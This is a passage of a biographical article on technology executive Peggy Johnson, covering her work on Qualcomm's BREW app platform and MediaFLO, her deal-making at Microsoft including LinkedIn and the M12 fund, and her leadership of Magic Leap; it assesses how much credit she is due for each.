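# Peggy Johnson: her career at Qualcomm, Microsoft, Magic Leap and Agility Robotics

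## How did Peggy Johnson become an engineer, and what did she do at Qualcomm?

Peggy Johnson is an American electrical engineer and technology executive. She worked from 1989 to 2014 at Qualcomm, the San Diego company that designs mobile-phone chips and licenses wireless patents, and from 2014 to 2020 at Microsoft. She then ran Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets, from 2020 to 2023, and has been chief executive of Agility Robotics, which builds humanoid robots, since March 2024. She has spent much of her career in business development, which involves finding and negotiating partnerships, licences, investments and acquisitions. People in this field might persuade a phone network to carry a product or find a start-up worth buying, but they rarely build the product themselves, so it is often hard to separate their contribution from that of the engineers and the chief executive.

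### From business student to software engineer

Johnson went to San Diego State University to study business. In an interview with the trade magazine Wireless Week in about 2010, she said she was delivering mail for a campus job when two secretaries in the engineering department mistook her for a new engineering student and got excited. They were so disappointed to learn she was only delivering mail that they spent half an hour persuading her to study engineering, and she changed her major that week. She said she had always liked mathematics and science, but nobody at her high school had ever pointed her toward engineering. A magazine profile, *Peggy Johnson, senior vice president, Americas and India, Qualcomm*, tells the same story, and SDSU College of Engineering's *Where are They Now?* (2018) attributes the switch to a chance meeting in the college. All three accounts presumably come from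 Johnson herself. She received her bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1985.

Before joining Qualcomm, Johnson worked as an engineer in General Electric's Military Electronics Division. Qualcomm's biographies of her mention that job in one line, without giving dates or naming a project.

### Trucks and handsets

Johnson joined Qualcomm in 1989 as a software engineer in its OmniTRACS division, which sold trucking companies a satellite system for managing their fleets. According to Qualcomm (2000), she was the division's director of business development, responsible for adding network management centres, the hubs that run the system, in Malaysia, Korea, Japan and Mexico. She also served as its vice president of technology, leading the customer software group.

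In 1997 she moved to Qualcomm Consumer Products, the handset business, as vice president of business development, and soon became vice president of sales. Qualcomm sold that business to the Japanese company Kyocera in 2000. Johnson, by then senior vice president of sales, also took on marketing at the new Kyocera Wireless, in what Qualcomm called a transitional role.

She returned to Qualcomm within the year. On 14 December 2000 the company named her senior vice president and general manager of a new division, Qualcomm Internet Services, and on 28 August 2001 Qualcomm (2001) announced her promotion to division president. Qualcomm's annual report for fiscal 2012 dates both appointments slightly earlier, to September 2000 and July 2001, probably because the company issued the press releases after she had started each job.

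### How BREW worked

The division was first described as comprising Eudora, an email program, and a loose set of wireless application projects. Its main business became BREW, the Binary Runtime Environment for Wireless, which Qualcomm (2001) introduced on 31 January 2001. At the launch, Johnson compared the phone industry to the personal-computer industry of the early 1980s. Manufacturers wrote applications for their own hardware or paid a few developers to adapt a few applications to a few models. BREW put a thin layer of software, under 100 kilobytes, between the application and the phone's chip, so that outside developers could write for many phones without learning each one's system software.

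Around that layer Qualcomm built a way to sell the programs. Two trade articles, DevX's *A Developer's-Eye View Inside the BREW Percolator*, from about 2002, and RCR Wireless News' *Qualcomm digs deeper with BREW to touch user interface*, from about 2004, fill in how it ran in practice:

1. A developer took Qualcomm's free development kit, wrote a program in C or C++, and tried it out on a Windows computer.
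2. The developer submitted the program to Qualcomm and to the carrier (the phone network), which tested and certified it.
3. The carrier placed the approved program in its "deck", the catalogue that customers saw on the phone's screen. The developer sold at a wholesale price and the carrier could charge more.
4. A customer picked the program and downloaded it over the air, in perhaps eight to fifteen seconds. It then ran on the phone itself. Under WAP, the older system for phone data, the phone had to fetch each new screen from a server.
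5. The carrier added the price to the customer's monthly phone bill.
6. Qualcomm's billing system divided the money among developer, carrier and Qualcomm.

Wayne Yurtin, chief executive of the developer RocketMobile, told DevX that developers received 80 percent of an application's price, while the carrier and Qualcomm received 10 percent each. On a $2.00 application, the developer would get $1.60 and the other two 20 cents each. RCR Wireless News put the developer's share at 70 to 80 percent. A carrier's markup could also change the shares. If the carrier charged $2.50 for the same application and kept the extra 50 cents, it would get 70 cents, and the developer's $1.60 would be 64 percent of what the customer paid.

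Qualcomm also planned to charge carriers a fee for enabling BREW, but it gave phone makers the software without a licence charge. Its interest in BREW was larger than its tenth of game sales, because it sold chips for phones that used CDMA (Code Division Multiple Access, a way for many callers to share the same radio frequencies) and collected patent royalties on them. Paul Jacobs, who oversaw Johnson's division, expected good applications to expand the whole wireless market.

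### What came of it, and whose work it was

Commercial BREW service began in November 2001, and Verizon Wireless launched it across the United States on 17 June 2002. Qualcomm (2002) reported that by that September KTF in Korea, KDDI in Japan and Alltel in the United States were also selling BREW applications. Games brought in most of the revenue. By early 2004 Qualcomm counted more than 100 million downloads, and one publisher, Jamdat Mobile, cited BREW sales of a million dollars a month.

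Qualcomm published running totals of what developers and publishers had earned. Qualcomm (2006) reported that the total passed $350 million in 2005 and $700 million by June 2006, and Qualcomm (2007) announced in March 2007 that it had passed $1 billion. The company calculated these totals by adding its own payments to the direct payments that certain carriers reported. At a developers' conference in 2010, Jacobs, by then chief executive, gave a total of $3 billion, which RCR Wireless News reported without explaining how it was calculated.

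Johnson left the division in January 2008, so some of the $3 billion was earned after her time there. Earnings grew by about $300 million in the nine months to March 2007. At that pace, the total would have been about $1.3 or $1.4 billion when she left, and more than half of the $3 billion would have been earned under her successor. This is a rough estimate, and the 2010 total may have included more kinds of payment than the earlier ones did.

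Qualcomm said at the launch that Internet Services had designed BREW "from the ground up". RCR Wireless News reported instead that the handset business had first used the technology to push software updates to new phones during manufacture, and that Qualcomm found the second use for it after the sale to Kyocera. The timing supports the second account. Johnson had run Internet Services for only about four months when Qualcomm announced BREW, so she can hardly have originated the technology there. She led the division as it turned BREW from an announcement into a working business with carriers in 31 countries. This was a large part of creating BREW, because the software had no value to developers until carriers sold phones with it and opened a catalogue. Jacobs credited her leadership when he promoted her, while she told Wireless Week that much of the success was down to the team.

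### "The first app stores"

In the same interview, Johnson named BREW as the achievement that stood out and said that her division "built the first app stores", which is not literally true. NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest carrier, opened its i-mode service in February 1999. Subscribers chose services from a menu on the phone and paid through their phone bill, and DoCoMo passed the money to the provider after keeping a commission of about 9 percent. In January 2001, about ten months before any carrier sold a BREW application, DoCoMo added i-appli, programs written in Sun Microsystems' Java language that customers could download and run on their phones. In 2004, Java still had a larger market than BREW and the support of more carriers and phone makers.

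BREW is more accurately described as one of the first app stores, and an early case of one company running the testing, delivery and payment system for many carriers. DoCoMo ran a store for its own network, whereas Qualcomm supplied the same system to about 60 carriers, by Johnson's count. Craig Holland, whose company Thumbworks made games for both BREW and Java, told RCR Wireless News that Java deals could be more complicated because they had no central contact like Qualcomm. In 2002, Qualcomm claimed only that Verizon was the first carrier to offer American customers such downloads "using the BREW technology".

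Johnson went on to call BREW the basis of today's app stores. Like BREW, Apple's store paid developers the larger part of each sale, and she was right that revenue drew in developers, whose programs drew in customers. But this similarity doesn't show that Apple or Google copied the arrangement, and she offered no evidence that they had.

The two kinds of store also differed in who controlled distribution. Under BREW the carrier did, and a developer had to satisfy each carrier as well as Qualcomm. Holland said that testing fees could make BREW programs more expensive to develop. David Rivas, a technology chief at Qualcomm's competitor Sun, described Qualcomm's approach as "You can take the BREW way or you can take the highway". Until 2010 Verizon charged $500 to certify an application, took 25 to 30 days to do it, and required developers to charge for their programs. RCR Wireless News reported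 that year that Verizon was cutting the fee to $100 and the wait to between 12 and 18 days, and would allow free applications and small purchases inside a game.

By then the business had been shrinking for almost three years. Verizon's marketing chief, John Stratton, told the 2010 conference that the company's BREW revenue had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. The iPhone had gone on sale that June, but the decline began before Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and Google opened Android Market that October. Stratton blamed smartphones, which had been drawing attention away from ordinary phones since 2005, and BREW's shopping screens, which had not changed since about the same time. Part of that period fell within Johnson's tenure, though the shop belonged to Verizon.

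Developers then moved to the new stores. Qualcomm responded by separating BREW's phone software from its delivery system and turning the software into Brew MP, an operating system for cheaper phones, according to PocketGamer.biz. This did not win developers back, and Xconomy's *Qualcomm Offers Cash Incentives, Broader Support, in Bid to Energize App Developers* (2010) found Brew MP less popular with them than the iPhone or Android. Andrew Gilbert, Johnson's successor, said that BREW programs sold for nearly $2 on average, against about 29 cents at Apple. The comparison favors BREW, since Apple's average presumably included many free downloads, which Verizon had not allowed. Still, 56 million of Verizon's 92 million customers had BREW on their phones in 2010, and Verizon kept the service running for them.

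### MediaFLO

From December 2005 to January 2008 Johnson was also president of MediaFLO Technologies, the technology business for MediaFLO, Qualcomm's system for broadcasting television to mobile phones. A separate subsidiary with its own management, MediaFLO USA, ran FLO TV, the American consumer service built on the system. It remained separate when Qualcomm reshuffled its executives in 2008.

FLO TV failed with the public. Qualcomm began selling it directly to consumers in 2009 and suspended those sales in October 2010. In December 2010 it agreed to sell FLO TV's radio frequencies to AT&T for $1.925 billion and set 27 March 2011 as the last day of service (Qualcomm, 2010). Observers had expected the closure for some time because of weak sales, according to *Qualcomm confirms Flo TV switch-off and sells spectrum to AT&T*. The American regulator approved the sale in December 2011 (Qualcomm,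 2011).

Qualcomm reportedly spent as much as $800 million on the venture, including $683 million for spectrum, according to TV Technology's *AT&T Takes Qualcomm Spectrum for $1.9 Billion*. Closing it would cost another $125 million to $175 million. On those figures Qualcomm came out at least $950 million ahead, though TV Technology's *AT&T buys FLO TV spectrum for $1.9 billion* noted that other estimates of the spending were considerably higher. The gain came from the rising value of the frequencies, which AT&T wanted for its 4G data network, rather than from mobile television.

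Crediting Johnson with the gain would be as odd as blaming her for the failure. About four fifths of the spectrum money went on licences that Qualcomm (2008) announced in April 2008, three months after she had left, and direct sales to consumers began a year after that.

### The Americas and India

The 2008 reshuffle divided Qualcomm's global business development into three regions, and Johnson became executive vice president for the Americas and India. The task was to get carriers to adopt 3G, the generation of networks that made mobile internet access practical, and with it Qualcomm's technology. Kanwalinder Singh, president of Qualcomm India and South Asia, continued to run the Indian business day to day and reported to her, according to CIOL's *Johnson to head Qualcomm India, Americas biz*.

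Johnson's account of this period in the Wireless Week interview is mostly about the markets. India had four nationwide CDMA carriers, and competition among them had helped bring handset prices down to around $20. The Indian government had also just auctioned 3G frequencies. In Latin America, where large areas would never get wired broadband, she expected 65 percent of phones shipped in 2012 to be 3G models. She didn't name any agreement she had negotiated herself, so her effect on those markets is hard to judge.

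In January 2011 Johnson became Qualcomm's president of global market development. She worked to turn new business opportunities into products and develop relationships with other companies, and also ran the global marketing organisation. Qualcomm hired Laurie Yoler, a Silicon Valley investment banker who had been an early adviser to Tesla Motors, to look for new deals and strengthen existing ties in the Valley, reporting to Johnson (Qualcomm, 2013).

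### Qualcomm Labs

In her new post, she also took charge of Qualcomm Labs, a subsidiary that tried to turn early ideas into businesses. Qualcomm had founded it on 24 August 2010 as Qualcomm Services Labs, with Isaac Babbs as general manager (Qualcomm, 2010). If a product matured, Qualcomm would move it to one of its divisions or make it a separate company. The first four services were small consumer applications. Neer notified a user's family and close friends when the user reached chosen places such as home or work. Qilroy let people hold conversations tied to a location, Vive let friends share recommendations, and Tapioca made short web links that worked on different kinds of phone.

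Johnson was still in charge of the Americas and India when the Labs opened, and nothing connects her with its founding. A biography published by the National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT) lists the Labs among her responsibilities in global market development. She was speaking publicly for it by May 2012, so she must have taken it over between January 2011 and then.

In May 2012 Qualcomm formed a partnership with EvoNexus, a non-profit start-up incubator in San Diego. Qualcomm (2012) invited proposals in fields such as connected objects, wireless health and education, and low-cost links for carrying network traffic. Winners would get money from Qualcomm Labs, mentors from its staff and free office space for up to two years. More than 100 applicants sought places in that round of the incubator. In November Qualcomm (2012) named the first three it would fund, with a total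 of $550,000, a very small sum for a company of its size. Arynga, which managed connected devices remotely, and FatSkunk, which detected malicious software on phones, got $250,000 each. Breadcrumbs, an app that kept an automatic diary of the user's day, got $50,000.

The Labs' internal projects were more productive. Xconomy reported that Qualcomm's work on wireless health started there before moving to a new subsidiary, Qualcomm Life. The Labs also produced Gimbal, software that let a shop's or brand's app detect a customer's location, using virtual boundaries on a map and small radio beacons, and send a relevant message. Johnson promoted both in a slide presentation, *Qualcomm Labs*, as part of a "digital 6th sense" that would link people to the objects and places around them. Her job title on the slides dates them to October 2012 or later. She featured none of the four original services.

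Gimbal moved into another subsidiary, Qualcomm Retail Solutions, and in April 2014 Qualcomm signed an agreement to make it an independent company (Qualcomm, 2014). Outside investors would take a controlling interest, and Qualcomm would keep a substantial stake. The founders of the Labs had planned for this as one of the possible exits. Qualcomm did not disclose a price, so it is unclear whether it made money on the project.

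It is unclear how much of this Johnson did herself. The NCWIT biography says she "oversaw" the Labs, but others were closer to the work: Babbs, then Liz Gasser, a vice president of the Labs who spoke for it when the EvoNexus money went out, and Rocco Fabiano, who ran the retail subsidiary and became Gimbal's chief executive. Derek Aberle, Qualcomm's president, spoke for the company on the Gimbal agreement. Johnson presented the Labs to the public, and it was part of her organisation, but there is no evidence that she chose its projects or negotiated Gimbal's independence. Four months after that agreement, she left to join Satya Nadella's management team, as announced in *Peggy Johnson to head Global Business Development at Microsoft* (Choney, 2014).

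## What did she do at Microsoft under Satya Nadella?

### Why Nadella hired from the phone industry

Nadella had been Microsoft's chief executive for six months when he hired Johnson in August 2014. The company's Windows system still dominated personal computers, but people were doing more on phones and tablets, where Apple and Google had surpassed it, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft hires Qualcomm exec to make more deals (Update)* (2014).

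Nadella's predecessor, Steve Ballmer, had tried to solve the problem by buying a phone maker. In *Nadella wraps up first year as Microsoft CEO*, Day (2015) recounted that Microsoft completed its $7.5 billion purchase of Nokia's phone unit two months after Nadella took over, and that the deal led to the largest layoffs in the company's history. In *Microsoft Taps Qualcomm Vet to Head Business Development*, Hernandez (2014) put the cuts at 18,000 people, roughly 14 percent of the workforce, most of them from the Nokia business.

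Nadella wanted Microsoft's software to run on other companies' devices as well as its own. He needed agreements with phone makers and software companies that Microsoft had long treated as enemies, and Johnson had spent years at Qualcomm persuading phone networks and handset makers to adopt BREW. Microsoft (2014) announced on 5 August that she would become executive vice president of business development, reporting to Nadella, and she started on 1 September.

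Johnson said at a conference in 2018 that she had never answered a recruiter's call while at Qualcomm until Microsoft called. De la Garza (2018) reports in *Microsoft Dealmaker Peggy Johnson Reveals the Story Behind the Company's Transformation* that Nadella had caught her attention by putting Office on Apple and Android devices, a kind of move Ballmer had often opposed. So Nadella had changed the policy before she joined, and her job was to find partners for it.

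To recruit Johnson, Microsoft gave her a one-time cash bonus of $2.5 million and a one-time stock award worth $5,346,791, according to the proxy statement it sent to shareholders in 2015. Together these make up the $7.8 million that the press reported. With her salary, annual bonus and ordinary stock award, she received $14.5 million for the fiscal year to June 2015. Of the five executives whose pay Microsoft disclosed, only Nadella received more, at $18.3 million.

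According to the vesting schedule in the proxy statement, Johnson received 67,088 of her 121,979 signing shares by June 2015 and was due the last of them in February 2017. Business Insider's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's first big hire* reported that she would have to wait until 2018 for all the signing stock, but the 2018 date applies to her ordinary stock award for that year.

### One deal team for the whole company

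Before Johnson arrived, each of Microsoft's product groups had its own business development staff. Nadella moved those staff under Johnson so that they could offer a partner something from any part of the company. Johnson described the arrangement to Griffith (2017) in *Microsoft's Head Dealmaker Plans to Keep Snapping Up Startups*. Her team looked for new technologies and trends, reported them to senior management and the product leaders, and then used one of three "levers", which were a partnership, an investment or an acquisition. She said Microsoft had missed things in the past because it relied on product leaders to notice them.

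Business Insider's *Microsoft's head of partnerships talks about the newer, friendlier Microsoft* reported that in Johnson's first year the company had announced partnerships with several "once-bitter rivals". Samsung is the clearest example. Microsoft sued it in August 2014 over royalties on patents used in Android phones, and the two settled in February 2015. That March, in a post under Johnson's name, Microsoft announced wider partnerships with device makers. Samsung agreed to install Office programs, the OneDrive storage service and Skype on some of its Android tablets before selling them. The deal put Microsoft's software in front of people who had not bought a Windows device and gave Samsung familiar office programs to offer business customers. The partnership lasted, with GeekWire calling the companies "new BFFs" by January 2016 and the two agreeing in 2019 to link Samsung's phones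 more closely to Windows computers. Johnson was not solely responsible for the improved relations, since the legal department under Brad Smith handled patent licensing.

In its proxy statement, Microsoft credits her by name with two other agreements from that year, neither of them with a longtime rival. One was with Cyanogen, a start-up whose phone operating system was a modified version of Android. Cyanogen agreed to build Microsoft's consumer apps into the system and distribute them. This let Microsoft reach Android phones without depending on Google, and it gave Cyanogen apps that could replace Google's. The agreement had little effect because Cyanogen stopped supporting its operating system at the end of 2016.

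The other was with Uber, which took over the part of Microsoft's mapping business that collected images, along with many of its engineers. Microsoft no longer had to pay to collect pictures that it could license from others, and Uber could make maps suited to its drivers. Uber later ran its own mapping cars. For Microsoft, the deal was closer to a sale than a partnership, and it did not improve the company's position on phones.

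Johnson's team also pursued carmakers. In January 2017 Microsoft announced a set of cloud tools that manufacturers could use to build their own in-car services, and she told Griffith that Nissan was the first to adopt it fully.

### Who bought LinkedIn?

On 13 June 2016, Microsoft announced that it would buy LinkedIn, the professional networking site, for $26.2 billion in cash. Bellstrom wrote in *Microsoft's Peggy Johnson claims a spot on the tech industry's glass cliff* (Fortune, 2020) that Johnson was perhaps best known for "spearheading" the purchase. Business Insider called her and her team "key" to it, and de la Garza listed it among the moves Microsoft's business development team made under her.

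The best evidence of who did what is the dated account of the talks in LinkedIn's (2016) proxy statement asking shareholders to approve the sale. The talks began on 16 February, when LinkedIn's chief executive, Jeff Weiner, met Nadella to discuss the companies' existing business together and the idea of combining them came up. A month later Weiner called Nadella to say that others were interested. Nadella replied that he had spoken to his board and that Microsoft had already begun work on an acquisition.

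The main competitor appears in the account as "Party A". TechCentral identified it as Salesforce, the business software company, and Marc Benioff, its chief executive, confirmed that he had given LinkedIn a "solid look", Fortune (2016) reported. The bidding went as follows, in dollars per LinkedIn share:

| Date in 2016 | Microsoft | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | | 160 to 165, up to half in cash |
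| 4 May | 160 in cash | |
| 9 May | | 171, half in cash |
| 11 May | 172 in cash | |
| 13 May | 182 in cash | 182, of which 85 in cash |
| 20 May | | about 188, of which 85 in cash |
| 5 June | | about 200, of which 85 in cash |
| 11 June | 196 in cash | |

LinkedIn's board chose Microsoft on 13 May, when the two bids were equal, and promised to negotiate with no one else until 12 June. It had discussed how certain the value of each offer was and Salesforce's need for its own shareholders' approval. Salesforce kept raising its bid anyway, and although LinkedIn could not respond, it could use the higher bid to press Microsoft for more. On 7 and 8 June, Weiner and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder who controlled about 53 percent of the votes, separately told Nadella that $182 a share was no longer enough and encouraged him to offer $200. Nadella wanted to discuss cost savings first. After that discussion,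 Microsoft settled at $196, which was 49.5 percent above LinkedIn's last share price before the announcement.

Nadella handled most of the talks on Microsoft's side. Bill Gates discussed the reasons for the deal with Hoffman on 9 May, at a meeting arranged before the talks began. Smith, Microsoft's president, told LinkedIn that a higher price would require a discussion of savings, and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, went through the possible savings with her counterpart on 10 June. The account of the negotiations between 16 February and 10 June does not mention Johnson. She also did not speak when Nadella, Weiner, Hood and Smith explained the deal to investors, according to the transcript, Microsoft's *MSFT Conference Call* (2016). Weiner stayed on as LinkedIn's chief executive and reported to Nadella (Fortune, 2016).

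Johnson may still have been involved. LinkedIn could describe only what its own side saw, and it mentions unnamed Microsoft executives at a meeting on 31 March and unnamed corporate development staff on a call in April. She may also have helped make the case for the purchase inside Microsoft. But Microsoft's 2015 proxy statement placed acquisitions in Hood's finance organisation and described Johnson's work as strategic transactions and partnerships. Johnson herself told Griffith that acquisitions were "a team sport for the senior leadership group", in which each member played a different role. Her description fits the evidence better than the claim of "spearheading" does. Nadella led the purchase, and Johnson's part in it is unclear.

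Microsoft completed the LinkedIn deal in December 2016 (GeekWire, 2016). It was Microsoft's largest acquisition (Bellstrom, 2020) until the company bought the games company Activision Blizzard for about $69 billion in 2023. LinkedIn grew quickly under Microsoft, with revenue of $1.46 billion in the quarter to June 2018, up 37 percent from a year earlier.

The same caution applies to the acquisition totals. Johnson told Griffith in April 2017 that Microsoft had announced 33 acquisitions since she started. By October 2018 the total was 49, including the $7.5 billion deal for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The count presumably includes Mojang, the maker of the game Minecraft, but others must have negotiated that deal, since Microsoft agreed to it two weeks after her first day.

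### M12

Johnson has a stronger claim to credit for M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Microsoft had invested in other companies before, including $240 million in Facebook in 2007. But she told Griffith that it had no early-stage fund when she arrived and that she thought it was missing early signs of new technology. Microsoft launched a fund in 2016 as Microsoft Ventures and renamed it M12 in 2018. Nagraj Kashyap, who had run Qualcomm's venture arm, managed the fund and reported to her.

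M12 invests Microsoft's money, whereas an ordinary venture fund raises money from outside investors and tries to earn them a profit. M12 buys minority stakes in young companies, usually alongside ordinary venture funds, and follows the companies' progress. Microsoft can then become a start-up's customer or partner, buy the whole company, or wait for another buyer and take a share of the sale price.

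Johnson wanted a return on the money, but her main reason for having a fund was information. She said she preferred to get to know a company when it was worth $5 million or $50 million rather than $500 million or $5 billion. Griffith asked what would happen if one of these companies became a competitor. Johnson answered that she would rather have her "nose under the tent early on", so she could prepare to compete with the company or work with it. This is a good reason for Microsoft to invest, but it might make a founder careful about taking the money.

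At a demonstration day, Johnson's team saw the work of Maluuba, a Montreal company that taught computers to understand written text, and considered buying a stake through the fund. After studying the company's technology and staff more closely, Microsoft instead bought all of it in January 2017.

The fund made 26 investments in its first year. Its portfolio grew to more than 80 companies within three years, according to Agility Robotics (2024), Johnson's current employer. In 2018 it also ran a competition with EQT Ventures and SVB Financial Group for companies with at least one female founder. The two winners shared $4 million in investment.

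These figures show how active the fund was, but not how well it did. Microsoft doesn't publish M12's returns, so outsiders can only look at individual companies. One of the best known was Element AI, also in Montreal. It was the first company to receive money from a separate fund that Johnson's group set up in 2016 for start-ups using artificial intelligence to address social problems. The software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for a reported $230 million, less than it had raised from investors. One disappointing result is weak evidence of how a venture portfolio performed, because such funds expect many of their companies to fail and rely on a few successes to cover the losses.

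### Outside boards and the wish to run a company

While at Microsoft, Johnson also sat on the boards of Live Nation, the concert promoter and ticket seller, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. She joined Live Nation's board while still at Qualcomm. Pollstar's *Qualcomm Exec Named To Live Nation Board* reported the appointment, which the company announced on 24 June 2013. BlackRock named her to its board in March 2018. An Aspen Ideas Festival biography from her Microsoft years lists both seats, along with one at PATH, a non-profit global health organisation. She has since left Live Nation's board but was still a director of BlackRock in early 2026.

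At Microsoft, Johnson advised on and arranged deals for businesses that other executives ran. She told the New York Times in 2020 that she had long wanted to become a chief executive. Bellstrom pointed out that only four women then led technology companies in the Fortune 500. Johnson stressed that she was leaving by choice, while Microsoft was "doing quite well". She went to Magic Leap, whose headsets competed with Microsoft's HoloLens.

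## What did she change at Magic Leap, and what came of it?

### A famous headset with few buyers

An augmented-reality (AR) headset adds computer images to the wearer's view of their real surroundings, while a virtual-reality headset replaces that view with a computer-made scene. Magic Leap's headsets have transparent lenses, each containing a waveguide, a thin plate that carries light from a tiny projector and releases it toward the eye. Sensors track the wearer's movements, so a virtual engine on a real table stays in place as the wearer walks around it.

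Rony Abovitz founded Magic Leap in Florida in 2010 and attracted investors including Google, Alibaba, AT&T and Johnson's old employer, Qualcomm. Accounts of the total invested differ. Digital Trends' *Magic Leap in trouble?* put it at about $2.6 billion when it reported on sales of the company's first headset, and Bellstrom put it at nearly $3.5 billion in July 2020.

That headset, the Magic Leap One, came out in 2018 at $2,295. Abovitz had wanted to sell at least a million, but his executives talked him down to a target of 100,000 in the first year. The news site The Information reported that Magic Leap sold about 6,000 in the first six months, which would have brought in less than $14 million at full price. The company had so many left over that it began giving them to employees, according to UploadVR, a trade site.

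In April 2020 Magic Leap cut about half of its roughly 2,000 jobs, according to TheWrap's *Saudi Arabia Takes Control of AR Pioneer Magic Leap*. *Magic Leap's Peggy Johnson* (Belanger, 2020) reports that the company had also tried to sell itself and that Abovitz resigned a month after the layoffs. Fortune (2020) reported at the time of the cuts that the company had already started to pursue large customers in health care, industry and finance. So Johnson's job was to make the move from consumers to businesses work, though it was not originally her idea.

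### Why she asked for the job

Johnson volunteered for the job when she heard that Abovitz was leaving, and started in August 2020. She had some experience of AR from both her previous employers. At Qualcomm she had worked with Vuforia, software that let phone apps recognise objects through the camera and draw graphics over them, and at Microsoft with HoloLens. Belanger wrote that Microsoft first imagined HoloLens as a gaming device and later aimed it at businesses because it was so expensive. Johnson thought Magic Leap's headset, patents and staff put it in a good position to make the same change.

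Bellstrom thought the appointment might be a "glass cliff", a term for companies' tendency to offer women the top job only in a crisis, when they are more likely to fail. Johnson said that October that she didn't worry about it at all and found it "exhausting" to hear the term when a woman became a chief executive.

Magic Leap was in crisis, but the glass cliff is a claim about a pattern across many appointments, so one case can't confirm it. There is also no evidence that Magic Leap's directors preferred a woman because the company was in trouble. The fact that Johnson volunteered doesn't settle the matter either. Bellstrom argued that women so rarely get the chance to run a "hard tech" company that they may have to accept a risky one to get in.

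### Businesses first

Johnson based her plan on the history of the mobile phone. Early phones were big, heavy and expensive, and businesses bought them first because they had a use for them. She expected AR to develop the same way, with sales to businesses paying for a later consumer product. "It's not a no; it's just not right now," she said of consumers in Fortune's *Magic Leap CEO Peggy Johnson is immersing her company in enterprise technology* (2021).

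By October 2020 she had chosen three uses for the headset: training, remote assistance and 3D visualisation. In remote assistance, a factory worker wears the headset while an expert elsewhere watches through its camera and circles the faulty part in the worker's view. With 3D visualisation, a team might meet virtually to review a product design.

She then narrowed the list of industries to health care, defence and manufacturing. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Magic Leap goes after medical customers with augmented reality headset* (2022), she said a headset would be easiest to accept for people who already wore something over their eyes at work, such as surgeons with magnifiers and factory workers with safety glasses. She said the military work was all about training. Military work was a sensitive subject because Microsoft's employees had protested against its $22 billion contract to supply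 headsets to the US Army. Magic Leap also used its own headsets to set up production in Mexico when the pandemic stopped travel.

Johnson had trouble keeping some of the managers who joined her. Tracey Trewin, the chief product officer, and Anuj Gosalia, the chief software and cloud officer, had both worked at Microsoft. They arrived in March 2021 and left that October, The Information reported.

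The same month, Johnson wrote that Magic Leap had an unusually strong collection of patents for a company of its size. The trade site Road to VR concluded that she wanted to earn a steady income from the patents. She was willing to let other companies use the technology in consumer products, but only if this also helped Magic Leap's enterprise business.

### Saudi Arabia takes control

Magic Leap needed outside money while it developed a second headset. It raised $500 million in 2021, but at a lower valuation. The company's value fell from $6.7 billion to $2 billion, according to PitchBook figures quoted by Vanian (2022) in *Augmented reality specialist Magic Leap is back with a new headset*.

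The next large sum came from the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which had led a $400 million round in 2018. During 2022 PIF bought $150 million of preferred shares and lent Magic Leap $300 million. The deal gave PIF a majority stake and the right to appoint four of the eight directors, according to Road to VR's *Saudi Arabia Gains Majority Stake in Magic Leap in $450M Deal*, which relied on the Telegraph's reading of accounts from Magic Leap's European division.

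PIF provided another $590 million in 2023 and $160 million in the first seven months of 2024, this time as debt it could convert into shares, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF Has Poured $750 Million Into Depleted AR Firm Magic Leap* (2024). SceneNow's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Backs Magic Leap With $205 Million* reported a further payment and put the fund's total since 2022 at $1 billion. The payments add up to about $1.4 billion, so SceneNow's total probably leaves out the $450 million from 2022.

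Johnson had found enough money to keep Magic Leap alive, but the company now depended on one investor's willingness to go on paying.

### Magic Leap 2

The second headset went on sale in the United States on 30 September 2022, the date the company had announced that July, according to *Magic Leap says its new augmented reality headset will launch in September* (Adamczyk, 2022). It started at $3,299. Johnson had said in January that it would cost "slightly" more than the existing model, which was priced between $2,295 and $2,995.

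The new headset was smaller and lighter than its predecessor and had a larger field of view, the area in which the wearer can see computer images. Images are cut off at the edge of that area, which spoils the effect. The reseller Channel XR's *Magic Leap 2 Mixed Reality Headset* lists a diagonal field of view of up to 70 degrees. Johnson said the taller field of view would let a surgeon look up at virtual screens and then down at an image on the patient.

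The other important addition to Magic Leap 2 was dimming, which could darken the background to make images stand out. A transparent display can only add light to a scene, so without dimming its images look faint in a bright place such as an operating room. During a demonstration, Vanian made a virtual Rolex solid enough to hide Johnson, then adjusted it until he could see her through it.

Vanian also found faults. The lenses made everything a little dark, as sunglasses do, and the images sometimes fluttered, though less than on other headsets he had tried. The wearer had to carry the computer in a separate pack, over the shoulder or at the waist.

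Johnson had been in charge for only two years when the headset went on sale, so Magic Leap's engineers had probably begun some of the work before she arrived. Her contribution was to choose the headset's markets and raise the money to finish it.

### How well did it do?

There is no public count of Magic Leap 2 sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in 2022 that neither Magic Leap nor Microsoft disclosed how many headsets it sold.

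The customers Magic Leap named in March 2022 included Farmers Insurance, the network-equipment makers Ericsson and Cisco, and two medical technology companies, SyncThink and SentiAR, which maps the heart. Brainlab, which makes software for reviewing surgical plans, and Heru, which was planning vision-correction applications, had early access to the new model. These medical companies were developing products that used the headset. Their interest is a good sign for the technology, but it doesn't show how many hospitals bought the headset. Johnson declined to name any customers in defence or manufacturing, two of her three chosen markets.

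In August 2024, Magic Leap's European business said in a British filing that the company would need more money that month, and again in January and June 2025, to pay its debts as they came due. It acknowledged "significant doubt" about whether the company could stay in business, but expected an unnamed investor to provide the money.

Bloomberg did not report the annual loss, but the other figures allow a rough estimate of the company's cash use. Magic Leap had $223 million in August 2022, and PIF supplied $750 million between the start of 2023 and August 2024. If nearly all of this was gone by the time of the filing, the company was spending almost $490 million a year more than it took in. To cover that, it would have had to sell nearly 150,000 more headsets a year at $3,299 each, even if they cost nothing to make. Johnson ran the company for only about the first 14 months of this two-year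 period, so the estimate also includes spending after her tenure.

It is unclear how much Magic Leap's workforce grew after the 2020 layoffs. The company had about 1,100 full-time employees in July 2024, according to The Verge's *Magic Leap laid off its whole sales team*. If the layoffs left about 1,000, the workforce had hardly changed. But Bloomberg reported that the company cut almost 80 percent of its staff after its first headset failed, in which case it must have hired several hundred people since.

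### Johnson's departure

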